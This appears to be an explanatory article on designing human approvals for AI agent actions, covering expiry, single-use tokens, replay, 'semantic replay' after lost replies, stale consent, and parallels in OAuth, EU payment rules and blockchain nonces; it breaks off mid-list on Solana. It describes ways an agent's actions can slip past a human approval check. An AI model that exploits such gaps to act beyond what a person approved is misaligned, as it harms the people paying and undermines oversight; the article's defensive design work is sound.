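# Expiry, single use and replay protection for human approvals of AI agent actions

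## How an old approval can authorize the wrong action

Human approval is a common safety measure for AI agents. Before a risky step, such as a payment or a deletion, the agent stops and a person allows or refuses the step. The agent may act seconds or days after the person answers, so the software has to store the answer and decide whether it still counts. Expiry limits how long an approval lasts, single use limits it to one action, and replay protection stops a copy of an old approval from passing as a new one.

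### From a decision to a piece of data

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the actions the model specifies. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) similarly describes an agent as a language model plus non-AI components that call and execute external tools. The model produces only text. In a tool call, it writes the name of a tool (a function the developer has made available, such as one that transfers money) and the details of the action, and the software runs the function.

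*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as any request that goes through a model and makes an outside system read, write, compute or send information. Nobody could approve every such call by hand, so developers normally ask for approval only when a call has consequences. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* recommends letting an agent read files and run tests without approval, requiring a person's approval for emails, grades and software releases, and reserving a two-person rule or an emergency procedure for destroying data.

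The approval step comes after the model writes a tool call and before the tool runs. According to *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for OpenAI's agent-building toolkit, when the model calls a tool that the developer has marked as needing approval, the toolkit records an interruption instead of running the tool. It gives the developer's application a list of pending items and a saved state of the run. The application gets a decision on each item, enters it in the saved state and resumes the run from there. If the reviewer needs time, the application can store the state and load it later. The agent in *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, an example from Temporal, which makes software for long-running processes, can pause for hours, days or indefinitely.

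An approval request is the question put to a person, and the approval is the person's decision. A request may go unanswered until it times out, and an approval may go unused long after it is given. By the time the tool runs, the person may have left, and the software can rely only on data. The approving system records the decision in its own approval record. It may also give the agent an approval token, which is data the agent presents later to show that the person agreed.

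Take a small firm whose agent pays its bills. At 09:00 on a Monday, a person approves a $500 transfer to a supplier for an open invoice. In the format that the UT Austin lecture uses, the approval holds five items:

- an action digest, which is a short fingerprint of the exact transfer and changes if the amount, the account or any other detail changes;
- the identity of the person who approved;
- the time of issue, 09:00;
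- an expiry time, after which the software must refuse the approval (the lecture allows fifteen minutes, so 09:15);
- a nonce, which NIST's *nonce*, an entry in the US standards institute's glossary, defines most simply as a value that is used only once.

When the agent is ready to pay, the software makes three checks. The time must be before 09:15. The digest of the transfer about to run must match the digest in the approval. The nonce must be unused, and the software marks it as used.

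The digest check catches an agent that gets approval for $500 and then tries to send $5,000. The failures described below are harder to catch because the agent submits exactly the transfer that the person approved. Not every system makes the other two checks. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found several agent runtimes whose approvals carry no nonce or expiry time of their own. According to the lecture, a common misunderstanding is that an approval stays valid until someone uses it.

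### Three ways the $500 goes wrong

The first problem is that the same token can arrive twice. At 09:01 the agent presents it and the bank pays. At 09:02 it arrives again, perhaps because a network component re-sent the message, a second copy of the agent picked up the same job, or somebody copied the token. The digest matches and the token doesn't expire until 09:15, so unless the software recorded the earlier use, the bank pays again and the supplier receives $1,000 in total. Security engineers call this replay. The definitions in NIST's *replay attack* entry describe an attacker who captures a message and sends it again, but an innocent retry does the same damage.

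The remedy is to consume the token, which means checking that it is unused and marking it as used in one indivisible step. If these were separate steps, two copies arriving together could both pass the check before the token was marked.

Ordinary payment software can duplicate transactions on a large scale without any AI. On Christmas Day 2021, a scheduling fault at Santander's British bank sent out £130 million in duplicate payments across 75,000 transactions (Harty, 2021, *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day*). The bank then had to work with the recipients' banks to get the money back.

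Making each token single-use does not stop one approval from producing several tokens. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a $500 transfer. The agent presents its token, the software consumes it and the money moves, but the bank's reply gets lost. The agent cannot tell whether the transfer went through, so it asks for authorization again. The approving system finds the person's earlier approval on file and issues a fresh token with a fresh nonce. That nonce is unused, so the check passes and a second $500 leaves the account, although the person approved only one transfer.

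Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay, meaning that an agent acts more times than one decision allowed, even though each token can be used only once. It can happen without an attacker. In their tests, agents repeated the request in about four of every ten runs with an uncertain outcome. Lost replies are one cause, but an agent that hands work to a helper or restarts after a crash may also request a new token for a transfer that has already happened.

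A use count stored with the approval prevents it from authorizing the same payment twice. The approval record states how many times it can be used, usually once, and the system looks it up by the action and the person's confirmation. A second request for the same transfer therefore retrieves the same record, which has no uses left. The count must survive crashes and restarts. Otherwise, the approving system loses its record of the first payment just when the agent is most likely to ask again. The count also limits only what the approving system allows. If the agent's software re-sends a payment already under way, the bank must recognize the repeat as well.

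The remaining failure can occur the first time an approval is used. The person approves the transfer at 09:00 on Monday, but the bank's service is down and the agent's run stalls until Thursday. By then the supplier has cancelled the invoice, or the account has changed hands. The token is still unused, the count is zero, and the digest matches because the transfer names the same amount and account. Of the items in the approval, only an expiry time of 09:15 on Monday gives the software a reason to refuse.

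An approved payment can go to the wrong account even when the tool call hasn't changed. If the call names "the supplier's default account" and the software looks up the number at the moment of payment, anyone who edits the supplier's details after the approval and before the payment redirects the money. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* uses the term "stale consent" for cases where an approved call has a different effect because something around it changed. In that paper's tests, language models produced 1,377 valid proposals for actions in four simulated settings. Approval tied to the tool, the session or the call's arguments allowed unsafe effects, broader than the person had agreed to, in 7.8% of those proposals.

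### Why one remedy is not enough

The table sets each failure against each remedy, for an approval with a use budget of one.

| What happens | Consuming the token | Counting uses per decision | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same token arrives twice | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it only after the expiry time |
| One decision yields several fresh tokens | No effect | Stops it | Stops it only after the decision's own expiry time |
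| The agent acts on an unused approval days later | No effect | No effect | Stops it |

Expiry does little to stop duplicate requests because they tend to come quickly. An agent that loses a reply at 09:01 may ask again at 09:02. An approval that expires soon enough to block the second request would often block the first payment too. Xu and colleagues list seven ways an approval can exceed its budget or reach the wrong party, but tracking individual tokens addresses only the reuse of an old token.

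Counting makes consuming nearly redundant for a budget of one, but not for larger budgets. Suppose the person approves two payments of $500, one now and one later in the week. If the agent's first token arrives twice on Monday and the software only counts, both payments go out on Monday and the count is still two out of two. Giving each permitted payment its own slot, which the software consumes separately, avoids this. Xu and colleagues handle budgets above one this way.

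The expiry time has to be tied to the human's decision rather than to each token issued under it. If every new token restarts a fifteen-minute limit, an agent that requests one every ten minutes can keep using Monday's approval until Thursday.

### Time as a stand-in for change

The 09:15 expiry is a guess about how long the facts behind the approval will hold. The transfer becomes wrong when the supplier cancels the invoice, which could happen one second after nine or never. If the invoice stays open and control of the account doesn't change, the approval is as sound after a month as it was on Monday morning.

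An expiry time can easily be too long. Muro's *After 'Allow'* describes a hypothetical $42,000 supplier payment that passes every policy control. Three minutes later the company places the supplier under fraud review, and two minutes after that the queued payment reaches execution. A fifteen-minute expiry would still have allowed the payment, because ten minutes would have remained.

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, found that an approval's age only loosely indicates whether it is stale. They used five simulations of systems that adjust themselves while running, including a network of connected devices, an online marketplace and a job dispatcher. A controller proposed actions, and a fixed rule judged whether each one was acceptable. The researchers then applied the rule to the same action eight steps later in the recording. The verdict changed in 5.3% of cases in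 the job dispatcher and 48.4% in the device network. Some of these cases were actions that had been refused and were now acceptable. Among approvals that were correct when given, between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer correct eight steps later.

The simulations also differed in how quickly approvals went stale. In the device network, about 48% of verdicts had changed after one step, and that share hardly moved afterwards, so a deadline of eight steps would have helped little more than one of ten. In the marketplace, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so a shorter deadline does help there. These percentages do not carry over to payments, because the verdicts came from a rule, not people, and a step lasts a different length of time in each simulation. The ninefold spread at the same number of steps is still good evidence that no single approval lifetime suits every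 kind of action.

A fixed deadline also reduced performance in the device network, where rejecting every approval older than a set age lowered the average score from −960 to −1,200. Shraga and colleagues did better by calculating a lifetime for each approval. They divided the distance between the current reading and the permitted limit by the recent change per step. If the network is losing 4% of its messages, the limit is 10% and the loss rate has been changing by one percentage point per step, the approval lasts six steps. This rule let no stale approvals through and kept the score at −960. A payment system can't calculate a lifetime this way, because an invoice stays open until the supplier cancels it and no reading drifts towards a limit beforehand. It has to use a fixed period instead.

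Software can check the current state as well as the expiry time. Just before paying an invoice, for example, it can confirm that the invoice is still open and the account is unchanged. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system of automatic checks on tool calls, ties each single-use confirmation to a particular revision of the underlying data for this purpose. Such a check covers only the facts its designer thought to include, so approvals still need an expiry time.

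### What these measures cannot do

These controls limit when the transfer runs and how often, but they don't check whether the person should have approved it. A careless approval at 09:00 produces a token just as valid as a careful one. Michael and Roesner note, citing earlier research on permissions, that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. Short expiry times may make this somewhat worse, since every approval that expires unused means another prompt. "Always allow" rules spare people the prompts, but they no longer tie each decision to a single action.

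The person may also have used good judgment but relied on false information. If the screen shows the supplier's name beside someone else's account number, the software will pay the wrong account, even if it pays only once and before 09:15. Xu and colleagues tested how much their own system depended on accurate tool descriptions by giving it false ones. With accurate descriptions, none of 9,584 test cases ended in an unsafe action. When the researchers labelled tools that change things as read-only, 9,302 cases (97%) did. The system still counted uses of each approval correctly, but it should never have granted those approvals.

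Approvals that are each valid can also add up to something the agent was told not to do. Suppose the firm's owner has told the agent to pay this supplier no more than $1,000 until a dispute ends, and a colleague who doesn't know about the dispute approves three transfers of $500 on three different days. The agent uses each approval once and before it expires, but the third transfer brings the total to $1,500 and breaks the owner's instruction. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies this kind of case and proposes showing the reviewer the combined effect of the pending action and the agent's earlier ones. This requires a record of the whole task, which no single approval contains.

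## OAuth authorization codes as one-time approvals

OAuth is the standard behind web pages that ask whether an application may, for example, read someone's calendar. When the person agrees, a server issues an authorization code. The application has minutes to exchange the code for access and can do so only once. Developers have spent more than a decade tightening the rules for these one-time approvals and arguing over how strictly to enforce them.

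Hardt (2012) set out the basic rules in *OAuth 2.0*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published as RFC 6749. A draft revision, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), merges the 2012 text with later security advice. The draft explains that before OAuth, applications asked users for their passwords, stored them and logged in as the user. Each application got far more access than it needed, and a user could cut one off only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too.

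### From consent to access token

OAuth involves four parties: a person, an application acting for that person, an authorization server that asks the person for approval and issues credentials, and a resource server that holds the data or does the work. Suppose the firm with the bill-paying agent uses OAuth to connect the agent to the firm's bank. The agent's software is the application, and the bank runs both servers.

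1. The software sends the person's browser to the authorization server, along with the software's identifier, the access it wants and a return address. At this point the server has a request but does not know who is at the browser.
2. The person logs in at the bank and sees which application is asking and for what. The software sees none of this, including the password.
3. If the person agrees, the server creates a code and records which application and return address it belongs to. It then sends the browser to the return address with the code attached. The browser, the software and the server now all have the code, but the software has no access yet.
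4. The software sends the code straight to the authorization server, together with its own credentials. The browser plays no part in this exchange.
5. The server checks that the code is valid, that it belongs to this application and that the return address matches. It replies with an access token, which never passes through the browser.
6. The software presents the access token to the bank's payment service, which is the resource server. The payment service checks the token and never sees the code.

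The person's agreement in step 3 is the approval, the code is an approval token, and the server's entry for the code is the approval record.

OAuth sends a code through the browser instead of the access token because browsers can leak data. Hardt notes that a code may end up in the browser's history or reach other websites, which can receive the address of the page a visitor came from. The rules therefore make a leaked code as useless as possible, and the more valuable access token travels only between the application and the servers. An approval token that passes through a chat window, a job queue or an agent's log is exposed in much the same way.

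### The limits on a code

Hardt's 2012 standard requires codes to be short-lived and single-use, and recommends a lifetime of at most ten minutes. If a code arrives a second time, the authorization server must refuse it. The server should also, when possible, revoke every token already issued from that code, though the standard allows exceptions for good reason.

*FAPI 2.0 Security Profile* (Fett, Tonge and Heenan, 2025) sets stricter rules for high-stakes uses. The profile began in finance and is also intended for health and government services. An authorization code may last at most 60 seconds, and the server must reject any code that has already been used.

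| Rules | Lifetime of a code | Second use | Tokens already issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt, 2012 | Short; at most 10 minutes recommended | Server must deny it | Server should revoke them when possible |
| Fett and colleagues, 2025 | At most 60 seconds | Server must reject it | No change to the 2012 rule |
| Hardt and colleagues, 2026 draft | Short; at most 10 minutes recommended | Server must deny it | Server should revoke them if the second request is otherwise valid |

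The 60-second figure came out of a discussion among the profile's developers, *Lifetime of authorization codes*, where participants said that several vendors already used about a minute by default. The main argument was that the server issues the code after the person has finished, so the 60 seconds covers only a quick exchange between computers. Many programs give up on a web request after 15 to 60 seconds anyway, and a fixed limit is easy to test. One participant objected that even three minutes had been too short with their own bank, which sometimes added a login check midway. Another replied that the server normally issues the code after all such checks, so they do not use up its lifetime.

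Separate deadlines also suit agent approvals, because a person may take an hour to answer a request, while the software needs only seconds to collect the answer. One deadline long enough for the person would leave the approval token valid for much longer than necessary.

### Why the server revokes tokens it has already issued

Suppose the server receives the same code twice, once from the application and once from a thief, and cannot tell which request is which. Refusing the second request is enough if the application's arrived first, but if the thief's did, the server rejects the application and the thief keeps a working token.

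The IETF's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues (2025), justifies revocation on the grounds that invalidating a code after its first use doesn't stop a thief who redeems it first. Revoking the tokens works whether the thief or the legitimate application redeems the code first. The drawback is that the legitimate application loses its token even when it was first, and must send the person back to the consent page.

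If any repeated use of a code triggered revocation, someone who had copied the code but could not redeem it could still cut off the legitimate application. Hardt and colleagues therefore say servers should first check everything else in the second request, including the application's credentials, and revoke only if the request is otherwise valid.

For an agent's payment, revocation may come too late, since the first request could already have moved the money. If a used approval is presented again, the approving system should still refuse it, hold any related action that has not yet run, and alert someone. Reuse is a less reliable sign of misuse here than in OAuth, because agents often resend a request when the reply is lost.

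### Tying the code to the application that asked for it

Under single use alone, the first request wins, whoever sent it. Two later additions to OAuth restrict who can win.

PKCE, short for Proof Key for Code Exchange, does this with a secret and a fingerprint of it. Before sending the person to the authorization server, the application generates a random string of 43 to 128 characters, called the code verifier. It then computes

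code challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(code verifier))

SHA-256 is a hash function, so anyone can compute the challenge from the verifier, but nobody can feasibly recover the verifier from the challenge. BASE64URL writes the result in characters that are safe in a web address. The application sends the challenge with its first request, and the server stores it with the code. To redeem the code, the application must send the verifier, which the server hashes and compares with the stored challenge. Someone who copies the code from the browser doesn't have the verifier, so they can't redeem the code even if they submit it before the application does.

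The 2012 checks tie a code to an application but not to one session of that application, so a code stolen from one person's session could pass every check in another. PKCE also prevents this, because each session has its own verifier and a code works only in the session that requested it.

In OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth, the application can instead check a nonce after it receives the tokens. Hardt and colleagues prefer PKCE because the server can detect the mismatch before it issues any tokens, and they require it with one narrow exception.

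If a server checks the verifier only when the original request included a challenge, leaving out the challenge disables the check. The IETF guidance prevents this by requiring servers to refuse a verifier if the code has no challenge. Software that handles agent approvals should likewise refuse an approval that is missing its action digest or nonce, instead of skipping the check.

DPoP, defined in the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The application keeps the private key and uses it to sign a short proof with each request. The server ties the tokens it issues to the matching public key, so a thief who copies a token cannot use it without the private key. WorkOS, a vendor of login software, explains that the application can also send a fingerprint of its public key at the start, which ties the authorization code itself to that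 key. The IETF document requires servers that use DPoP to support this option, but applications need not use it.

PKCE protects the authorization code only until the application exchanges it, whereas DPoP also protects the access token. PKCE's verifier could be logged on its way to the server, but DPoP's private key never leaves the application. DPoP proofs can also leak, so the IETF guidance requires the resource server to prevent their replay. DPoP offers little protection if an attacker takes over the application and its keys.

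Some people working on OAuth 2.1 concluded that single use of authorization codes is unnecessary because PKCE already provides all the security it would add. Aaron Parecki, the draft's editor, summarized this view on the working group's mailing list in October 2021. Pieter Kasselman replied by asking what would stop an attacker who found both the code and the verifier in a log.

An agent's approval must be single-use as well as tied to its holder. PKCE and DPoP shut out every application except the one that started the flow, but the duplicate payments in the firm's case come from the firm's own agent. In OAuth, a second token does little harm in the hands of an honest application that already has access, whereas a second payment by an honest agent costs the firm $500. If two copies of the agent pick up the same job, both may hold the verifier and the private key, and so pass both checks.

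### The dispute over "if possible"

Under OpenID Connect, servers should check "if possible" whether an authorization code has already been used. Heenan, in *OIDCC appears to override single-use nature of auth code in RFC6749*, objected that this wording weakens the 2012 OAuth standard and proposed changing it to "must". The replies explain why the working group chose the softer wording.

Brian Campbell recalled that many developers wanted authorization codes to contain all their information, protected by cryptography, so that the server wouldn't need to store anything. But a server that stores nothing can't detect when a code is used a second time. Storing the codes doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a large service runs many copies of its server, and one copy may accept a code that another has just redeemed.

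Michael Jones added that some services had deliberately let their copies catch up afterwards, because waiting for all of them to agree on every exchange would be slow and expensive. Many of these services were running before the 2012 standard was finished, and OpenID Connect was meant to work with them. Its certification tests therefore give only a warning if a server accepts a code twice within 30 seconds of issuing it, but the server fails if it accepts a reused code after that. The group closed Heenan's complaint without changing the text.

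A similar argument took place over an earlier version of FAPI, in *The read only spec should not contain 'if possible' in section 5.2.2*. One participant feared that a strict rule would force servers to keep every used code forever, but a server can delete a code's record once the code expires, because it refuses expired codes anyway. Fett and colleagues point out that servers can use a code's lifetime to decide when to clear the list of used codes.

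The FAPI developers adopted the strict rule through Heenan's *FAPI-R*, which restated the 2012 requirement because developers often missed it and OpenID Connect's wording added to the confusion. Heenan later co-wrote the 2.0 profile, whose rule on used codes omits "if possible".

The question of whether servers must enforce single use came up again during work on OAuth 2.1. Jones (2021), in *Authorization code reuse and OAuth 2.1*, would at most soften this requirement from "must" to "should", and would still forbid applications to reuse codes because reuse plays a part in some attacks. The October 2026 draft still requires servers to return an access token only once for each code.

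Other defences have come to depend on single use. A November 2025 email to the OAuth list, signed Frederik, recommends that if an application suspects someone has sent it a foreign code, it should redeem the code, then immediately revoke and discard the resulting token. This works only if nobody can redeem the code again.

Developers also disagree about how much the lifetime matters. Some hold that single use provides the security and that a shorter lifetime is helpful but not essential. This is consistent with the practice of Auth0, a large login provider, which lets codes last the full ten minutes but strictly enforces single use. Others treat a short lifetime as the fallback when single use fails. Fett and colleagues suggest a lifetime of about one minute for servers that cannot detect reuse.

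The first view is right about codes that an application has already redeemed, because a code's expiry time no longer matters once the server has marked it as used. But if an application crashes before it redeems its code, only expiry makes the code harmless, as with the firm's stalled payment.

The case for leniency is weak for agent approvals. A login service that issues two access tokens for one code can revoke them once its servers synchronize, but a bank cannot revoke a transfer. A program's retry after five seconds would fall well inside the 30-second window. Strictness is also much less of a burden, because people approve actions one at a time, whereas a login service may handle a huge number of codes. Waiting a fraction of a second to check a single authoritative record will hardly slow people down.

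### One-time links and lost replies

Under FAPI, the application first sends the details of its request directly to the authorization server and gets back a link, which it passes to the person's browser. The link must expire in less than ten minutes, but it also has to last long enough for the person to open it. Fett and colleagues warn that this can easily take more than 30 seconds on a poor connection, or when the person has to choose a browser.

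Some servers also make the link single-use. Fett and colleagues advise these servers to mark the link as used when the person authorizes the request, not when the page loads, because some software opens links in advance and could use up the link before the person sees the page.

Agent approval requests often reach people as links in email or chat, where scanners and preview tools open them automatically. Loading the page should therefore neither use up the request nor count as approval.

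The second FAPI lesson concerns refresh tokens, which let an application get new access tokens without asking the person again. Some servers rotate them, so each use returns a new refresh token and cancels the old one. If a thief and the application both try to use the same token, whichever goes second will present a cancelled token. The server cannot determine which of them did so, and it therefore revokes the active token and the underlying grant, much as it does with a reused code. For applications without their own credentials, Hardt and colleagues require refresh tokens to be either rotated or tied to a key.

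Fett and colleagues forbid rotation except in extraordinary circumstances. If an honest application loses the reply containing the new token to a network fault, or fails to save the token, it is left with a cancelled token and no way to retry. Fett and colleagues also say rotation adds no security under FAPI, because FAPI already requires applications to have credentials and ties access tokens to their keys. A server that has to rotate, for example while moving to new infrastructure, must let applications retry with the old token for a limited time.

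FAPI still keeps authorization codes single-use, even though the reply to a code exchange can get lost as easily as the reply to a refresh. The profile doesn't discuss the difference, but a likely explanation is that the person has just agreed and is still at the browser, so they can agree again. A refresh may happen weeks later with nobody there. An agent that uses an approval hours after the person gave it is closer to the refresh case, so a strict single-use rule for such approvals needs a safe way to recover from a lost reply.

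### Approval on the person's phone

The ordinary flow is designed for a person sitting at the browser where the request began. In *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (CIBA), Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021) describe a flow in which the application starts the request and the person answers on a separate device, usually a phone. Their examples include a call centre confirming a caller's identity and a shopper authorizing a payment at a till. The design is well suited to an agent that works in the background while its owner is elsewhere.

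The application sends the authorization server a request that identifies the person, for instance by phone number. The server replies at once with an identifier for the request and a lifetime in seconds, and then typically contacts the person's phone. The application can learn the outcome in three ways:

- In poll mode it keeps asking, by default at least five seconds apart.
- In ping mode the server notifies it that a result is ready, and it then collects the tokens.
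- In push mode the server sends it the tokens directly.

In the first two modes, the identifier works like an authorization code. The server checks that it issued the identifier to this application, and the identifier stops working after one successful exchange.

The server must give every request a lifetime, and may consider one the application suggests. The example in the specification uses 120 seconds. The lifetime starts when the server receives the request and must cover both the person's decision and the application's collection of the tokens. If the person approves after 118 seconds and the application next asks for the tokens at 121, the approval is lost. The ordinary authorization code flow avoids this because the server issues the code, with its own lifetime, after the person approves.

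A person who answers on a different device may approve the wrong request, so CIBA allows a binding message, a short text shown on both devices for the person to compare. The message is optional in the 2021 specification, but ConnectID's (2026) profile for an Australian identity service requires it for requests to share identity details, and it must state the purpose in readable words. CIBA also has an optional user code, a secret that the person gives to the application beforehand, to stop strangers from sending requests to the phone.

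A background agent has no second screen for the person to compare with the message, so the message would have to describe the action itself, such as a $500 payment to a named supplier. This would inform the person but not limit the tokens issued afterward, which carry the access the application requested.

### The code is single-use, but the access token is not

Both flows end with an access token, which is designed to be reusable. Hardt and colleagues describe an application that presents the same token to the resource server repeatedly until it expires, then uses a refresh token to get another. The access tokens in Hardt's 2012 examples last 3,600 seconds. The authorization server applies its policies when it creates the token. After that, the resource server only needs to check that the token is valid, and this check does not cover how many actions the person intended to approve.

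In the firm's case, the agent's software redeems the code at 09:00:05 and receives a token that allows payments from the firm's account until 10:00:05. It can pay the supplier $500 at 09:01, repeat that payment at 09:02 and pay somebody else at 09:30. The software has used the code only once, and its PKCE and DPoP checks all succeed. OAuth has worked as intended, because the person granted an hour of access to a payment service, but an agent approval is supposed to cover one transfer.

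Narrower access solves part of the problem. When OAuth's usual permission labels are too coarse, Fett and colleagues recommend an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets an application describe the access it wants in more detail, such as the payee and amount of a payment. A token for a specific $500 payment would stop the agent from paying somebody else, but the agent could still present it twice unless the payment service checks whether it has already been used.

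A new authorization code does not always mean that a person made a new decision. Hardt and colleagues let a server approve a repeated request without asking the person again if it can be sure the request comes from the same application. This spares people needless prompts when they sign in, but with agent approvals it would allow the semantic replay that Xu and colleagues describe. A developer who builds agent approvals on OAuth has to turn off this automatic approval for risky actions and make the payment service consume the approval itself before it pays.

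## Transaction signing in banking, blockchains and agent payments

An OAuth access token lets the firm's agent make payments for an hour. With transaction signing, the person approves one payment, and the resulting code works only for that payment.

In a typical bank design, the person's phone or card reader displays the amount and the payee. When the person confirms, the device computes a code from those details and a secret key, and the bank checks the code against the payment it is about to make. If the agent's software has changed $500 to $5,000, the code won't match. European banks must link codes to payments this way for most online payments. Blockchains, which are ledgers shared and maintained by many independent computers, require a signature on every transfer, and newer payment schemes for AI agents also use signatures. All of these methods tie an approval to its payment fairly well,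 but they differ much more in whether an unused approval ever expires.

### The EU's one-time codes

EU Regulation 2018/389 sets technical standards for "strong customer authentication", in which payers prove who they are in at least two of three ways: with something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) or something they are (a fingerprint). A successful check produces an authentication code, which serves as the approval token.

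Article 4 requires the bank to accept each code only once. Codes must be impossible to forge or to work out from earlier codes, and the bank must block further attempts after at most five failures in a row.

Article 5 adds what the payments industry calls dynamic linking. For a remote payment:

- the payer must be aware of the amount and the payee;
- the code must be specific to both;
- the code that the bank accepts must match the amount and payee that the payer originally agreed to;
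- any change to either one invalidates the code.

The bank also has to protect the payment details on the payer's screen from tampering. Otherwise the payer could produce a valid code for a payment they never saw.

Suppose the firm banks in the EU and someone approves the $500 transfer at 09:00 on Monday. If the code arrives a second time at 09:02, the bank refuses it under Article 4. If the agent's software submits a different amount or account, the code fails under Article 5. But if the payment is delayed until Thursday, neither article stops it, because neither sets an expiry time for the code.

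Article 4 of the EU rules limits how long a payer may be inactive after logging in to an account online to five minutes. This closes abandoned sessions but does not set an expiry time for a code already waiting in a queue. Banks can set the lifetimes of their codes themselves, so the five-minute limit does not support a claim that EU rules require approvals to expire after five minutes.

Dynamic linking also ties the code only to the amount and the payee, not to the payment reference, according to an analysis on Finextra written while the rules were still a draft. When someone pays a credit card bill, the payee is the card company, and the reference determines whose balance goes down. The firm has a milder version of this problem if it owes the supplier $500 on each of two invoices, because a code for one also fits the other. An action digest for an agent's payment should therefore include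 the invoice number.

Article 5 is looser still for batches. When a payer approves several payments together, the code need only be specific to the total and the named payees. Under that wording, an agent could change a batch that pays three suppliers $500 each so that one receives $1,300 and the others $100 each, and the code would remain valid. A digest of the full list of payments would catch the change.

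### One approval for a series of payments

Finextra also objected that "only once" works badly for a series of payments. The draft let a payment company use strong authentication only for the first payment in a series. Finextra presumed that the company would have to present the original code again for each later payment, which Article 4 forbids.

The adopted rules avoid the contradiction by letting a single-use code approve a series of payments. Under Article 14, the payer authenticates when creating, changing or first starting a series with the same amount and payee, and the bank may then skip authentication for the remaining payments.

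The objection still partly holds for anyone who relies on single use to limit spending. Once someone has used a code to approve a monthly payment of $500, the bank won't accept that code again, but this doesn't stop later payments in the series. Article 14 fixes the amount and the payee but sets no end date. Any limit on the number of payments has to come from the terms of the series.

The EU is about to replace these rules, and the new ones deal more directly with series of payments. The final compromise text of the Payment Services Regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) requires strong authentication when a payer remotely sets up a mandate, a standing instruction that lets a payee collect money, with the payment provider's involvement. A new article covers recurring transfers that the payer's bank sends at the payee's request. The bank may skip authentication for each transfer if the payer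 authenticated when setting up the agreement and the agreement states how often the payee will ask and for how much. If the amounts can vary, the agreement must also state when. An approval for an agent's recurring payments could usefully contain the same terms, plus an end date, which the article does not require.

Another provision lists raising a spending limit among the actions that need strong authentication because they carry a risk of fraud. The same reasoning applies to agents, since a spending limit offers no protection if the agent's software can raise it by itself.

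For single remote payments, the text keeps the link to a specific amount and payee. Its authentication articles do not repeat the once-only rule or the five-minute limit. They leave such details to new technical standards, which the European Banking Authority must draft within a year after the regulation enters into force.

The regulation was not yet law in early November 2026. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none. Parliament's second reading, signature and publication were still to come, although the chair of the responsible committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unamended. *Ue*, an Italian news agency report published by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor on the day of the vote, calls the Council's vote formal adoption, which readers could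 easily mistake for the end of the process. It says the regulation will start to apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication, so even if the EU published it in December 2026, the first obligations would not begin until mid-2028.

### Ethereum numbers each transaction

On a blockchain, no bank checks a signed transfer before the money moves. Anyone who holds a validly signed transfer can submit it, so the network itself has to reject replays.

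Ethereum, the largest blockchain for programmable transactions, numbers each account's transactions and calls each number a nonce. Suppose the firm pays its supplier in a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar.

1. At 09:00 the firm's account has sent 41 transactions, numbered 0 to 40, so the next must be number 41.
2. The firm's wallet software prepares a transaction that moves $500 to the supplier. It contains the number 41 and a chain identifier, which names the network. The person signs it.
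3. The computers that run the network check the signature, the chain identifier and the number. All three are right, so the $500 moves and the account's next number becomes 42.
4. At 09:02 a copy arrives. It still has the number 41, so the network rejects it.

The network uses up the number even if the transfer fails, for instance because the account holds too few tokens. Retrying a failed payment therefore requires a new signature.

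The transaction has no expiry time, so Monday's approval remains valid until another transaction from the account uses number 41. If the signed message sits in a queue until Thursday, the payment can still go through. On a busy account, another transaction will usually have used the number by then, because the network will not process number 42 before number 41. The firm can also cancel the payment deliberately by sending a harmless transaction with the same number, for a small fee.

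The chain identifier dates from 2016, when Ethereum split into two networks with a common history. Accounts, keys and transaction numbers matched on both networks, so someone could copy a transfer from one and submit it on the other. Developers fixed this by including the network's identifier in the signed data. A company that runs an agent in both a test system and a live one has the same problem on a smaller scale. An approval should specify which system it is for, so that approving a payment in the test system cannot release real money.

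### Permits add a deadline

Many Ethereum tokens also accept permits, under the ERC-2612 standard. A permit is a signed message that lets someone else draw tokens from the signer's account. It names the owner, the spender, the maximum amount, a nonce and a deadline, and the signature also covers the network and the token.

In the firm's case, the person signs a permit at 09:00 that lets the supplier collect up to $500, with a deadline of 09:15. The supplier submits it to the token's contract, the blockchain program that keeps the token's balances. The contract checks the deadline, the signature and the nonce. It then marks the nonce as used and records an allowance of $500, which the supplier can draw. If the supplier waits until Thursday to submit the permit, the contract rejects it because the deadline has passed.

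However, the deadline applies only to submitting the permit. The allowance has no expiry under the standard. A supplier who submits the permit at 09:10 on Monday can wait until Thursday to take the money, even if the invoice no longer exists by then, unless the firm has reset the allowance to zero. Similarly, an OAuth code that expires within a minute can yield an access token that lasts an hour. If a developer adopts such a design for agents, the deadline should cover the step that moves the money.

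### Solana's short window and how to remove it

On Solana, a faster blockchain, ordinary payments carry the hash of a recent block instead of a transaction number. A block is a batch of transactions the network has processed, and its hash is a fingerprint of it. The wallet software adds the hash before the person signs, and the network accepts the transaction only while that block counts as recent. *Drift Protocol Exploit*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives that period as roughly 90 seconds.

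Within the window, the network's computers keep a list of the transactions they have processed and reject any repeat. After the window, they can delete the entry, as an OAuth server can delete an expired code. The firm's payment can go through at 09:00 or 09:01, but the stalled copy will have expired by 09:02 and can't go through on Thursday.

Ninety seconds is too short for some purposes. If a payment needs signatures from two people and one of them is on a plane, the first signature lapses before the second arrives. Solana therefore offers durable nonces:

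1. The firm creates a nonce account, a small record on the blockchain that stores a single value.
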